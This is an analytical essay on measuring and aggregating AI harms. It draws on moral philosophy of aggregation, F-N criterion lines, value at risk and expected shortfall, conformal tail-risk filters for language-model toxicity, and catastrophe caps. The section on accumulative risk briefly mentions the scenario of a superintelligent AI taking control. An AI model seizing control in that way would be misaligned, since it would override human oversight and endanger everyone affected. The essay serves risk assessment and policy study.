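Norcross (1998), in *Great harms from small benefits grow*, reaches the same conclusion by comparing risks. He argues that one person dying is better than five million people each running a one-in-a-million risk of dying, because about five of them would die. He also argues that those five million people running that risk is better than all of them having a headache for a day. People make a similar choice when they accept a small risk of dying in a crash to drive to a pharmacy for painkillers. One death is therefore better than five million headaches.

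The philosopher Michael Otsuka would reject the first step. As *On limited aggregation* (Tomlin, 2017) describes his position, he would not add up many people's small risks of death and weigh the total against a serious harm that one person is certain to suffer. But this can mean letting about five people die to save one, which is an awkward result for anyone assessing AI, where many of the worst risks are tiny for each person and shared by millions.

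### Comparing people one at a time

The best-known argument against adding harms up comes from T. M. Scanlon's *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998). Equipment in a television station's transmitter room has fallen on Jones, who is receiving extremely painful electric shocks. A rescue would interrupt a World Cup match for 15 minutes, and the match won't end for an hour. Scanlon thinks we should rescue Jones now, however many people are watching. The reasoning runs roughly as follows:

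1. A moral principle is acceptable only if nobody could reasonably reject it.
2. People can object only on their own behalf, so the viewers can't pool their complaints.
3. Jones's complaint about waiting is stronger than any one viewer's complaint about missing 15 minutes.
4. So a principle that made Jones wait would be unacceptable.

Bertram (2006), in *Philosophers and the World Cup*, doubts that the intuition reflects common moral convictions. The more serious difficulty is in step 2. If people can't pool their complaints, it is hard to explain why a rescuer should save five strangers from death instead of one. Zhang (2024), in *Individualist Theories and Interpersonal Aggregation*, finds that Scanlon's solution fails, but argues that reasoning from each individual's position can still justify counting numbers in some cases but not others.

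*How should we aggregate competing claims?* (Voorhoeve 2014) defends a rule of that kind, called Aggregate Relevant Claims. A person's claim to help is stronger the more the help would benefit them and the worse off they would be without it. A claim is relevant only if it is strong enough compared with the strongest competing claim. Under this rule, rescuers should satisfy the largest total of relevant claims, weighted by strength. Enough cases of paraplegia can therefore outweigh one death, but no number of headaches can.

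Voorhoeve (2015), in *Why One Should Count only Claims with which One Can Sympathize*, decides which claims are relevant by asking what a person could permissibly do with their own resources. A person may prevent their own paraplegia instead of saving a stranger's life, but may not let the stranger die to prevent their own headache. The paper also reports an online survey of 532 people, mainly philosophy students and members of a philosophy mailing list. About 64% said that enough cases of paraplegia could outweigh a death but that headaches never could, and 31% said that neither could. Only about 5% accepted that enough headaches could outweigh a death, as expected harm implies. Voorhoeve warns that the sample isn't representative, even of philosophers.

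A real case supports the same conclusion. In 1990, Oregon officials ranked treatments by cost-effectiveness for Medicaid, the public health program for people with low incomes. They put capping teeth ahead of treating terminal appendicitis, and the public was outraged.

These intuitions do not defend the binary measure, because they concern the harm to each person, while a catastrophe line applies to the total. Model B's $10 billion catastrophe might take $1,000 from each of ten million people, none of whom would have a stronger claim than a victim of one of Model A's minor harms. Scanlon and Voorhoeve would also both object to a line at more than 50 deaths, because it gives no weight to an accident that kills one person, although that person loses as much as each victim of a larger accident.

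### The trouble with counting only some harms

Tomlin's main objection to the relevance rule is that it fails when a group contains people with different claims. Suppose that ten mild impairments outweigh one severe impairment, ten severe impairments outweigh one death, and mild impairments aren't relevant to death. A lifeboat crew can reach either 100 people facing mild impairment or ten facing severe impairment, so it heads for the 100. Then it learns that the first group also includes someone who is dying. Mild impairments stop counting, because a death is at stake. That leaves one death against ten severe impairments, so adding a dying person to the first group has made that group less worth saving, and the crew has to turn around.

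The rule could instead compare each claim only with the strongest claim in the other group. Tomlin has a counterexample to that too. One dying person is weighed against ten people facing severe impairment, and the ten narrowly win. Then one person facing mild impairment joins the dying person's side, and a billion people facing mild impairment join the other. The rule counts the one person's claim because the strongest claim against it is a severe impairment, but it ignores the billion claims because the strongest claim against them is a death. The one added person could therefore tip the decision toward the smaller group.

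An AI risk score based on the first version would have the same flaw. If a system caused many minor harms and then also gained a small chance of killing someone, the minor harms would stop counting and the system's score could fall.

Repeated decisions create another problem. Suppose a million people face 1,000 decisions, each a choice between saving one of them, chosen at random, from death and sparing all of them a day's headache. Always saving the one person gives everyone 1,000 days of headaches in exchange for avoiding about a one-in-1,000 risk of death, and many of them would rather take the risk. The philosopher Joe Horton argues that partial aggregation gives unacceptable answers in cases with risk and multiple decisions. Wu (2021), in *Aggregation and Reductio*, replies that partial aggregation really conflicts with certain principles about choosing over time, and that those principles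 are mistaken.

Mann (2020), in *The Relevance View*, defends Voorhoeve's approach against Tomlin, and *Limited Aggregation's Non-Fatal Non-Dilemma* answers another of Horton's arguments. Critics also say that intuitions about a billion headaches are unreliable because nobody can picture that many, an objection that applies equally to intuitions about a billion deaths. Mann (2026) takes up the objection about headaches in a doctoral thesis.

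### One large accident or many small ones

People who agree to count only deaths can still disagree about whether one accident that kills 1,000 people is worse than 1,000 accidents that kill one person each. Expected harm treats them as equal. With a line at more than 50 deaths, the binary measure counts the large accident once and the small ones not at all. But it treats ten accidents that kill 100 people each as ten times worse than the one that kills 1,000. For the same total number of deaths, the binary measure is therefore lower when the deaths are spread across accidents too small to cross the line, or concentrated in a few very large ones.

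Rheinberger and Treich use "catastrophe aversion" to mean a preference for deaths to be less concentrated in single events when the expected number of deaths is the same. The US president and vice president fly separately so that one crash can't kill both. Yet the economist Thomas Schelling argued that a family of four choosing among four aircraft, one of them defective, should fly together, because then nobody would be left to grieve. Both choices are meant to avoid a harm other than the deaths themselves, either the loss of a government's leaders or the grief of survivors. An analyst can include such harms in the severity of each outcome without giving large accidents extra weight just for being large.

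Regulators who want to give disasters extra weight can do so through the slope of an F-N criterion line, which limits how often accidents may kill N or more people. The table compares two lines that both allow accidents with 10 or more deaths once in 100,000 years. The expected deaths are for a system with only one possible accident, which happens as often as the line allows.

| Deaths | Slope −1: highest frequency | Slope −1: expected deaths a year | Slope −2: highest frequency | Slope −2: expected deaths a year |
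| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 1 in 100,000 | 0.0001 | 1 in 100,000 | 0.0001 |
| 100 | 1 in 1 million | 0.0001 | 1 in 10 million | 0.00001 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10 million | 0.0001 | 1 in 1 billion | 0.000001 |

Høj points out in *F-N Criterion lines* that frequency times deaths is the same at every point on a line with a slope of −1. On a line with a slope of −2, frequency times the square of deaths is the same at every point, so one accident that kills 1,000 people counts as much as a million accidents that kill one person each.

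A slope of −1 is neutral between small and large accidents only when each accident is considered separately. If a system's whole curve lay along the line, its tail index would be 1, and its expected deaths would be infinite unless the number of deaths had an upper limit.

Evans and Verlander (1997), in *What Is Wrong with Criterion FN‐Lines for Judging the Tolerability of Risk?*, object that such lines can give unreasonable and inconsistent verdicts. Evans and Høj (2023), in *FN-criterion lines, criticism by Evans and Verlander*, give an example with the line F = 1/N. One system has 0.1 accidents a year that kill 10 people each, and another has 0.01 a year that kill 100 each. Both are on the line. If a regulator assesses them as one system and doubles the limit to 2/N, the combined curve is at most 55% of the limit. The two systems look much safer together than either does alone because each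 reaches its own limit at a different number of deaths.

An operator could exploit this by combining systems. If both accident rates were 50% higher, each system would fail by itself, but the combined system would reach 82.5% of its limit and pass. Evans and Verlander recommend minimizing expected disutility instead. This requires deciding how bad each size of accident is, then averaging those values weighted by probability. The expected disutility of a combined system is the sum of the expected disutilities of its parts.

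Catastrophe aversion can also conflict with fairness. Keeney (1980), in *Equity and Public Risk*, shows that a preference for sharing risk equally implies accepting more bunching. For example, suppose that one policy will certainly kill one particular person out of two, while another gives each of them an independent 50% chance of dying. Both policies average one death. The second is fairer, but it has a 25% chance of killing both. Let u(n) be the badness of n deaths, with u(0) = 0. Someone who prefers the second policy must think that

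½u(1) + ¼u(2) < u(1),

which simplifies to u(2) < 2u(1). So for that person, two deaths together are less than twice as bad as one, which is the opposite of catastrophe aversion.

The argument assumes that the two risks are independent and that only the number of deaths matters. The conflict would disappear if a coin toss decided which of the two people died, because their chances would be equal and exactly one would die, but few real hazards work this way.

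### What people prefer

Surveys mostly suggest that people prefer the risk of a rare, severe accident to that of many small ones. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission had written the opposite in 1975, that the public seemed to accept many small accidents more readily than rare, severe ones with less total impact. Of the 19 results on life-and-death choices that Rheinberger and Treich tabulate, 13 show a preference for risks that concentrate deaths in fewer events, three show the opposite preference, known as catastrophe aversion, and three are mixed. When researchers asked 222 people about the London Underground, 67% thought 25 to 30 deaths in separate accidents were worse than the same number in one accident, while 20% agreed that the single accident was worse.

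People's choices depend heavily on wording. In an experiment by Tversky and Kahneman, people chose between a program with a certain outcome and a gamble to protect 600 people from a disease. When the researchers described the outcomes as deaths, 78% chose the gamble, in which all 600 might die. When they described the same outcomes as lives saved, 72% chose the certain outcome.

Researchers have also reached opposite results on Keeney's trade-off. Hammerton and colleagues (1982), in *Equity and Public Risk*, asked whether it was better to lose one unidentified person out of 100 for certain or to expose each of the 100 to an independent 1-in-100 risk of death. Of the 118 people asked, 100 chose the certain death. In a later replication, 42 of 53 preferred the shared risk.

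Rheinberger (2010), in *Experimental Evidence Against the Paradigm of Mortality Risk Aversion*, notes that many agencies give extra weight to large accidents without evidence that ordinary people want them to. Rheinberger's experiment on road accidents found that people weighted accidents as if raising the number of deaths to the power of 0.84, so one accident that killed six people counted as much as about 4.5 accidents that killed one person each.

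This is weak evidence about AI catastrophes because the choices were hypothetical and most involved fewer than 1,000 deaths. People may also underreact to large death tolls because they can't grasp them, in which case their answers would reflect that limitation rather than a considered preference. Attitudes also vary with the hazard, and one study of nuclear power did find catastrophe aversion.

### Raising severity to a power

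A severity-weighted measure can include catastrophe aversion by replacing each severity s with sᵍ. If g is above 1, a loss ten times as large counts more than ten times as much. For Models A and B, which have harms of $1,000, $1 million and $10 billion, a power of 1.1 gives these contributions:

| | Model A | Model B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Minor harms | 2.00 billion | 0.02 billion |
| Serious harms | 0.40 billion | 0.08 billion |
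| Catastrophes | 0.01 billion | 1.00 billion |
| Total | 2.40 billion | 1.10 billion |

The totals are no longer in dollars, but their ratio would be the same in any currency. Model A is about 2.2 times worse. A slightly higher power reverses the ranking.

| Power g | Number of $1,000 losses equal to one $10 billion loss | Which model is worse |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.84 | 760,000 | A, by a factor of 43 |
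| 1 | 10 million | A, by a factor of 8.5 |
| 1.1 | 50 million | A, by a factor of 2.2 |
| 1.2 | 250 million | B, by a factor of 1.8 |
| 1.5 | 32 billion | B, by a factor of 43 |
| 2 | 100 trillion | B, by a factor of 99 |

The ranking changes at a power of about 1.16. No survey could reliably distinguish a power of 1.1 from one of 1.2, and F-N lines with slopes between −1 and −2 correspond to powers between 1 and 2. The choice of power therefore affects this ranking as much as the choice of catastrophe line affects the binary measure.

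Raising severity s to a power g above 1 also makes the average harder to estimate. If severity follows a power law with tail index a, then sᵍ follows one with index a/g. When g is 1.2, an index of 1.1 falls to 0.92. Because this is below 1, the average of sᵍ is infinite unless severity has a ceiling.

Raising each loss to a power above 1 also makes the total depend on what counts as one incident, as the binary measure does under SB 53. Treating 1,000 thefts of $2 million as one loss of $2 billion doesn't change ordinary expected harm, but with a power of 1.2 it makes the thefts count about four times as much.

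And no finite power avoids Norcross's conclusion. It only increases the number of small harms needed to outweigh a disaster.

### Disasters with no recovery

Some writers argue that human extinction, or a permanent collapse of civilization, should be treated separately because the number of deaths doesn't determine how bad it is. After any smaller disaster, survivors can rebuild and change the rules that failed. Extinction leaves nobody to do this and prevents all the lives that would have come later. An accident that killed all 8 billion people would kill only 1% more than one that killed 7.92 billion, and even at a power of 2 it would count only 2% more. Someone who thinks extinction would be far worse can't express that by adjusting g.

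A permanent authoritarian regime could close off a better future without mass death, so a scale based only on deaths would miss that loss.

Putting a price on extinction doesn't settle how much weight it should get. Rheinberger and Treich describe an estimate by the judge and legal scholar Richard Posner, who multiplied 12 billion people by $28 million each to get $336 quadrillion. Posner set the value per life high to reflect the horror of extinction, but others think the total is still far too small. If it included all possible future people, it could become so large that a tiny reduction in the risk of extinction would outweigh any ordinary benefit, a kind of conclusion Nordhaus rejects.

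How much worse extinction is than a slightly smaller disaster also depends on whether preventing people from existing harms anyone. On a view like Scanlon's, where what matters is who could object, people who never exist seem to have no complaint. Extinction would still be terrible for the 8 billion people it killed, but treating it separately would need another justification, such as the loss of everything humanity had built.

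Another, more practical reason is that regulators improve safety rules by studying accidents, and they can't learn from a disaster that kills everyone.

### Small harms that build up

Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, argues that small harms can themselves cause the disaster. In this "accumulative" risk, harms that people usually classify as ethical or social problems build up until they pass a critical threshold. The more common view is that an existential catastrophe would come from one decisive event, such as a superintelligent AI taking control.

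Such a buildup can be hard to see one step at a time. Norcross discusses a puzzle by Warren Quinn about a person connected to a device with 1,000 levels of electric current. Each increase is too small to feel and earns the person $10,000, so it always seems worth accepting, but the last level is agony. Norcross argues that some of the increases must make a real difference, because otherwise the person would be as comfortable at the end as at the start. A judge that compared each level only with the one before could approve all 1,000 increases, but it would detect the harm if it compared each level with zero.

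A test that scores AI outputs one at a time makes the first kind of comparison. Suppose an AI service makes a million errors a year, each costing $100. There is also a 10% chance that the errors together destroy trust in a financial institution and start a panic costing $100 billion.

| | Each error scored alone | Whole year scored together |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Probability of a loss of at least $1 billion | 0 | 10% |
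| Expected harm | $100 million | $10.1 billion |

The binary measure ignores the $100 million of direct losses, while expected harm counts them. Both measures miss the panic because they score outcomes one at a time. Adding up separate scores assumes that each harm would be just as bad if it were the only one. Raising each score to a power doesn't help, because none of the scores includes the panic.

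Scoring the whole year together can correct both measures, but the assessor needs a model of how the harms combine and how quickly society recovers from them, not just a larger sample of outputs. For example, suppose AI adds 10 units of damage a year to an institution that repairs 20% of its accumulated damage annually and collapses at 60 units. The damage levels off at 50, where the amount repaired each year equals the 10 units added, and the institution survives indefinitely. If the amount added later rises to 13 units a year, the damage climbs toward 65 and the institution collapses five years after the increase.

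In this example, a 30% increase in small harms makes a disaster certain when there would otherwise be none. Nobody has good estimates of such thresholds or repair rates for real institutions, so Kasirzadeh's account describes a possible route to catastrophe but not how likely it is. The account also doesn't rule out a decisive moment, since passing the threshold could be one, even though no single output would have caused it.

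Assessing each company separately can hide the danger even when the assessment covers a whole year. If ten companies each added 1.3 units of damage a year, each could correctly report that its own system would never push the damage above 6.5 units, even though together they would cause the collapse.

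## Is there a measure that keeps the strengths of both?

The binary measure ignores how far a loss goes past the catastrophe line, and expected harm can obscure a chance of disaster among many small harms. Several other measures are designed to avoid both faults, but each still requires somebody to choose a number. For the invented Models A and B, that choice determines which model looks worse.

### Value at risk and expected shortfall

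Banks and insurers summarize bad years with two related figures. The 1% value at risk is the loss that only 1% of years exceed. The 1% expected shortfall is the average loss in the worst 1% of years.

To apply these to A and B, treat the routine harms as constant. Model A then loses $1.1 billion every year and Model B loses $30 million, and either can have a $10 billion catastrophe on top. (If the routine harms are independent, A's total varies by only about $10 million from year to year, so the simplification changes little.)

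Model A's 1% value at risk is $1.1 billion. Model B's is $30 million, because only 0.995% of its years include a catastrophe. If B's rate rose from 0.01 catastrophes a year to 0.0101, its value at risk would jump to about $10 billion. But if each catastrophe cost $10 trillion instead of $10 billion, B's value at risk would stay at $30 million. Like the binary measure, value at risk doesn't reflect how severe losses are beyond a certain point.

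Value at risk can also make two systems look riskier together than apart. Suppose two independent systems each have a 0.8% chance a year of losing $1 billion and otherwise lose nothing. At the 1% level, each system's value at risk is zero, because its chance of a loss is below 1%. The chance that at least one of them has a loss is about 1.6%, so the pair's value at risk is $1 billion. A developer could keep this risk out of its reports by assessing the systems separately.

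In *Coherent Measures of Risk*, Artzner, Delbaen and colleagues (1999) proposed four properties that a risk measure should have. One is that the risk of a combination should never exceed the sum of the separate risks, which rules out this result. Expected shortfall satisfies that condition. In the example, it is $0.8 billion for each system and just over $1 billion for the pair.

For A and B, expected shortfall depends heavily on the fraction of years it covers.

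| Years included | Model A, average loss | Model B, average loss | Which is worse |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All (expected harm) | $1.10 billion | $0.13 billion | A, by a factor of 8.5 |
| Worst 10% | $1.11 billion | $1.03 billion | A, by 8% |
| Worst 5% | $1.12 billion | $2.03 billion | B, by a factor of 1.8 |
| Worst 1% | $1.20 billion | $10.03 billion | B, by a factor of 8.4 |
| Worst 0.01% | $11.1 billion | $15.0 billion | B, by a factor of 1.4 |

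The ranking of the two models changes at about the worst 9% of years, so it now depends on the chosen fraction, as it previously depended on the catastrophe line. Nothing about the two models makes 5% a better choice than 10%.

The last row shows a less obvious weakness of expected shortfall. The measure averages losses over a fixed fraction of the worst years, so if that fraction is very small, it reveals little about how often catastrophes happen. Model B has 100 times as many catastrophes as Model A, but their average losses in the worst 0.01% of years are fairly close. In both models, nearly all of those years include a catastrophe, and B's average is higher only because about half of its worst years include two.

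Like expected harm, expected shortfall is infinite if the tail is heavy enough, whatever fraction of years it covers.

### Checking a forecast against what happened

A regulator who receives one forecast of a system's losses from its developer and another from an auditor will want to know which forecaster to trust. The usual method is to score each forecast against what happens and compare the average scores. This works only if the true value gets the best average score in the long run. Statisticians call a measure "elicitable" if some scoring rule makes this true. The mean is elicitable because it minimizes the average squared error, and the median because it minimizes the average absolute error. *On the Measurement of Economic Tail Risk* (2014) explains that if a measure isn't elicitable, comparing forecasting errors can't show which forecast is best, whatever scoring rule the regulator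 uses.

Value at risk is elicitable under mild conditions. Expected shortfall is not, as the statistician Tilmann Gneiting proved in *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* (2009). An example shows why:

1. One system loses exactly $1 billion every year. Another loses $10 billion in one year out of 100 and nothing in the rest. For the worst 10% of years, both have an expected shortfall of $1 billion.
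2. Suppose some scoring rule worked. A forecast of $1 billion would then get the best average score for either system.
3. Now let a coin toss decide each year which system is in use. The average score for any forecast is halfway between its averages for the two systems, so $1 billion must still be the best forecast.
4. But the expected shortfall of the mixture is $1.45 billion, because 0.5% of years have a $10 billion loss and the rest of the worst 10% have a $1 billion loss. So no such rule exists.

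Fissler and Ziegel (2015), in *Higher order elicitability and Osband's principle*, proved that value at risk and expected shortfall are elicitable as a pair, under conditions that financial data usually meet. In the example, the two systems have the same expected shortfall but different values at risk ($1 billion and zero), so no single pair of forecasts is right for both, and the contradiction no longer arises.

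One rule of this kind works for positive losses. Let v be the forecast value at risk, e the forecast expected shortfall, q the fraction of years covered and L the actual loss. The score, where lower is better, is

ln e + z/e, with z = v + max(L − v, 0)/q.

If v is correct, the average of z is the true expected shortfall, so e can be scored like a forecast of an ordinary average. However, *Elicitability and its Application in Risk Management* (2017) points out that only joint forecasts can be compared, so an auditor who publishes an expected shortfall without a value at risk can't be scored.

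Even a valid scoring rule can't reliably identify the better forecaster until the rare events happen. Suppose one forecaster gives the correct figures for Model B's worst 10% of years ($0.03 billion and $1.03 billion), while another forgets about catastrophes and gives $0.03 billion for both. With losses in billions, the careful forecaster's long-run average score is about 1 and the careless one's is about 31, where lower is better. But in every year without a catastrophe, the careless forecaster scores better, with −2.5 against 0.06. There is a 61% chance of no catastrophe in 50 years, in which case the regulator would trust the wrong forecaster.

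Expectiles are another option. The 99% expectile is the level at which the average excess loss above it, multiplied by 99, equals the average shortfall below it. It is about $1.2 billion for A and $5 billion for B. *What is the best risk measure in practice?* (2013) notes that expectiles are elicitable on their own, as long as the average loss is finite. However, they are hard to explain to anyone outside statistics, and the ranking again depends on the chosen weight. With a weight of 9 instead of 99, A's expectile is $1.1 billion and B's is $0.9 billion.

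### Controlling the worst outputs of a language model

Researchers have applied expected shortfall to language models, usually under its other name, conditional value at risk or CVaR. Chen, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Tail Risk Control for Large Language Model Alignment*, use it to limit toxic responses without retraining the model. (They are a different group from the Chen and colleagues who studied follow-through on harmful requests.)

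Their method filters the model's output. For each prompt, the model writes several responses, and an automatic judge scores each one for toxicity. The filter keeps only the responses that score below a threshold, and if none do, the model declines to answer. To choose the threshold, the researchers use a sample of prompts that also have human ratings, which they treat as the truth. They record the worst human rating among the responses that each threshold would let through. They pick the most permissive threshold for which an upper confidence bound on the expected shortfall of those ratings stays within the target.

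The method guarantees, with a chosen confidence such as 95%, that the expected shortfall of the filtered outputs is at or below the target. This holds even if the judge agrees poorly with people, although a poor judge makes the filter reject more responses, which raises the cost. The guarantee requires ratings to have an upper limit and future prompts to come from the same population as the sample. The main version also relies on a large-sample approximation, and *Occupancy-based Quantile Risk Control* (2026) warns that the approximation may fail when the sample is too small.

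Chen, Shen and colleagues tested the method on 10,000 prompts with LLaMA 2 7B, using 60% of the prompts to set the threshold and the rest to check it. To save money, they used an existing toxicity model in place of human raters and a deliberately biased copy of it as the judge. The filtered model met its targets for average toxicity in the worst 50%, 25% or 10% of cases. These targets ranged from 0.15 to 0.35 on a scale from 0 to 1.

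Very rare catastrophes barely affect the average score of the worst 10% of responses. If one response in a million were catastrophic and got the maximum score of 1, it would raise that average by at most 0.00001. For such a response to matter, the average would have to cover a far smaller fraction, and the sample would then contain too few responses to estimate it. One of the alternative bounds in the paper holds for samples of any size, but with 6,000 prompts and 95% confidence it assigns the maximum score to the worst 1.75% of cases. Its result for the worst 1% would therefore be the same whether the model was harmless or terrible. Sharper bounds help, but by the 3/n rule, even limiting the score at which the worst millionth of cases begins takes about three million prompts.

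A 2026 successor, *Adversarially Robust Control of Conditional Value-at-Risk via Rockafellar-Uryasev Conformal Inference* (Chen, Shen and colleagues), drops the assumption that prompts stay the same. Its method adjusts the threshold after every response, tightening it when recent losses are too high and relaxing it when they are low. The guarantee holds even if an adversary chooses the losses, provided the losses have an upper limit. After T rounds, the average of the worst cases so far exceeds the target by at most a constant divided by √T.

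They tested this on Llama 3.2 3B with a target average toxicity of 0.1 in the worst 15% of cases. The average stayed close to the target, even when they made the responses offered to the filter more toxic over time. A fixed threshold, set on the first 1,000 samples, kept toxicity well below the target but blocked far more responses than necessary.

The proof guarantees that the excess over the target will be below 0.1 after roughly 25,000 rounds for the worst 15% of cases, but only after more than 600 million rounds for the worst 1%. These are worst-case figures, and the filter settled much faster in the tests. A more basic limitation is that the filter learns from the true loss after each round. This is fine for rude comments, but with billion-dollar losses, the filter would get its first useful feedback only after a disaster.

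*Conformal Risk Training* (2025) also uses the tail target to train the model, but its guarantee still holds only if future cases resemble the sample. So far, all these methods control common harms, at rates far higher than anyone would tolerate for a catastrophe.

### A cap on catastrophes, then the lowest average

A simpler combination uses the two original measures in turn. An evaluator first rejects every system whose probability of catastrophe is above a cap, then chooses the remaining system with the lowest expected harm. As with aviation's separate limits, a developer can't make up for exceeding the cap by reducing small harms. This rule also gives a single choice among the systems that pass, which aviation's limits don't do.

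| Cap on catastrophes | Models within the cap | Choice |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 50 years | A and B | B |
| 1 in 1,000 years | A | A |
| 1 in 100,000 years | Neither | None |

In the middle row, choosing A over B adds $1.07 billion a year in minor and serious harms and prevents 0.0099 catastrophes a year, or $108 billion in added harm for each catastrophe prevented. Each of those catastrophes would cost $10 billion. A regulator who sets this cap should know that it means accepting almost 11 times as much harm as the prevented catastrophes would cause. That may be reasonable if the $10 billion leaves out important damage, such as the collapse of public trust.

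Under the cap, a system just over the limit is also ruled out even if its expected harm is low. If B's developer cut its catastrophe rate to 0.0011 a year, B's expected harm would fall to $41 million, about 27 times less than A's, but B would still exceed the 1-in-1,000 cap.

The second step needs an estimate of how severe the average catastrophe would be, which may be impossible to get. A regulator could avoid this by averaging only the harms below the line and using only the cap for those above it. Both parts would then be easier to estimate, but a $1 billion disaster would count the same as a $10 trillion one.

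### Guarantees for the worst events

Some engineers prefer to show that a system can withstand a severe accident rather than estimate how often one would happen. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues argue in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* that AI needs both approaches. They looked at nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarine operations, and found that all five combine firm guarantees against unacceptable events with probability estimates for everything else.

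In nuclear power, the guarantee comes from a short list of severe but credible accidents. For example, engineers assume that a cooling pipe bursts and that the worst single failure of a safety system happens at the same time. They must then show that emergency cooling would still prevent damage to the core. The result is a pass or a fail, not a probability. A separate probabilistic analysis covers thousands of other accident sequences, using realistic assumptions instead of pessimistic ones.

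The guarantee covers only the accidents on the list. Touzet and colleagues note that analysts using this kind of analysis had struggled to predict accidents like Three Mile Island, where equipment failures and human errors compounded each other. The probabilistic analysis is meant to find such combinations.

For AI, the harder part is getting any guarantee at all. Engineers can calculate how hot a fuel rod will get, but nobody can derive how a large neural network will behave from its design. Touzet and colleagues therefore call for research on AI systems whose safety developers can verify, so that guarantees become possible for the most severe risks. Until then, the firmest guarantees are probably about the systems around the model. If Model B could cause a $10 billion loss only by moving money, its developer could cap the size of the transfers that the payment system accepts from it. That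 would work however B behaved, as long as B could not bypass the payment system.

They also outline how the probabilistic half might work. Developers would build the risk models, independent experts would audit them, and regulators would compare the results with thresholds set in advance. They leave the choice of thresholds to policymakers.

### When no system passes, or nobody can tell

If no system meets the cap, the rule amounts to a ban. The regulator may want that, but a ban has risks too. Suppose people now do the work without AI and cause 0.05 catastrophes a year. Rejecting Model B because it causes 0.01 a year would leave the higher risk in place. The comparison should therefore include the existing way of doing the work.

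A regulator who wants to approve something anyway could choose the system with the lowest probability of catastrophe. Following that rule strictly would mean accepting any amount of ordinary harm for the smallest reduction in that probability. The regulator could instead add a penalty for expected catastrophes to each system's expected ordinary harm, but this is expected harm again, with the penalty as the severity weight.

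Developers can also try to bring a system within the cap by making it refuse some requests. Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, works out the minimum. If a system's error rate is μ and the cap is α, it has to refuse at least

(μ − α)/(1 − α)

of its inputs. One model that Kotte tested made errors at a rate of 24% when picking out names in text, so it would have to refuse at least 15.6% of inputs to meet a 10% cap.

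For catastrophes this minimum is tiny. Model B produces one catastrophe per 100 billion outputs, so it could meet a cap of one in a trillion by refusing only nine outputs in a trillion, if all nine were catastrophic. With a filter no better than chance, it would have to refuse everything. The filter also has to keep working when conditions change. Kotte moved filters from one dataset to another in 16 cases where the system's error rate was above the target, and the filtered output missed the target in 14 of them.

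A cap can also be too low to check. For a model that produces a billion outputs a year, a cap of one catastrophe in 1,000 years means one per trillion outputs. By the 3/n rule, showing that a system meets this cap would take three trillion outputs without a catastrophe, or 3,000 years of use. The one-in-10,000 probabilities that Angell and colleagues estimated are 100 million times larger than this cap.

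A model that produces no catastrophe in a million test outputs could still cause up to 3,000 catastrophes a year, so the outcome depends on who has the burden of proof. Both models pass if the regulator has to prove a violation, and both fail if the developer has to prove compliance. Either way, the cap doesn't affect the choice between A and B.

A cap also has to specify whether it applies to each use or to each year. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (2026) warns that the same system can look safe per use and dangerous per year. For example, a limit of one catastrophe per trillion outputs would allow one per millennium if a model produced a billion outputs a year, but one per century if it produced ten billion.

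### Reporting several lines at once

An assessor can publish estimates at three to five catastrophe lines, each with its own range, instead of choosing a single measure. The table adds 95% confidence ranges to the earlier rates for A and B. An assessor could reach these ranges after one typical year without a catastrophe, assuming the harms are independent.

| Loss of at least | Model A: true yearly rate | Model A: range from one year's records | Model B: true yearly rate | Model B: range from one year's records |
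| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $1,000 | 1,000,100 | 998,000 to 1,002,000 | 10,020 | 9,800 to 10,200 |
| $1 million | 100 | 81 to 122 | 20 | 12 to 31 |
| $1 billion | 0.0001 | 0 to 3 | 0.01 | 0 to 3 |
| $100 billion | 0 | 0 to 3 | 0 | 0 to 3 |

The table shows that A is worse for small and medium losses, but the records can't establish which is worse for large ones. A single number would hide this difference between the two halves of the table. Estimates in the lower half have to come from something other than counting, such as scenario analysis or expert judgment, and the assessor should label them that way. If analysts put A's rate of billion-dollar losses between 0.00001 and 0.001 a year and B's between 0.001 and 0.1, B looks worse at that line, but on much weaker evidence than the first two rows provide.

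The counts alone leave a wide range of possible values for expected harm. A million losses between $1,000 and $1 million could add up to anything from $1 billion to $1 trillion. If we know only the true rates in the table, Model A's expected harm could be anywhere from $1.1 billion to $1.1 trillion, and Model B's from $40 million to $31 billion. Adding more lines narrows these ranges, but publishing the average loss between each pair of lines alongside the counts is easier. For the lower bands, that average comes straight from the records.

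With those averages, a reader can calculate expected harm, cap losses at any of the published lines, or estimate expected shortfall by simulating many years. The decision-maker still has to judge how much worse one $10 billion loss is than ten million losses of $1,000, and how large a loss above the top line could be, because the table can't show either.

The decision-maker also has to choose which value in a range to act on. Suppose the cap is one billion-dollar loss in 2,000 years, or 0.0005 a year, and the analysts' best estimates are the true rates. Model A passes and Model B fails on those estimates, but both fail if judged by the upper ends of their ranges.
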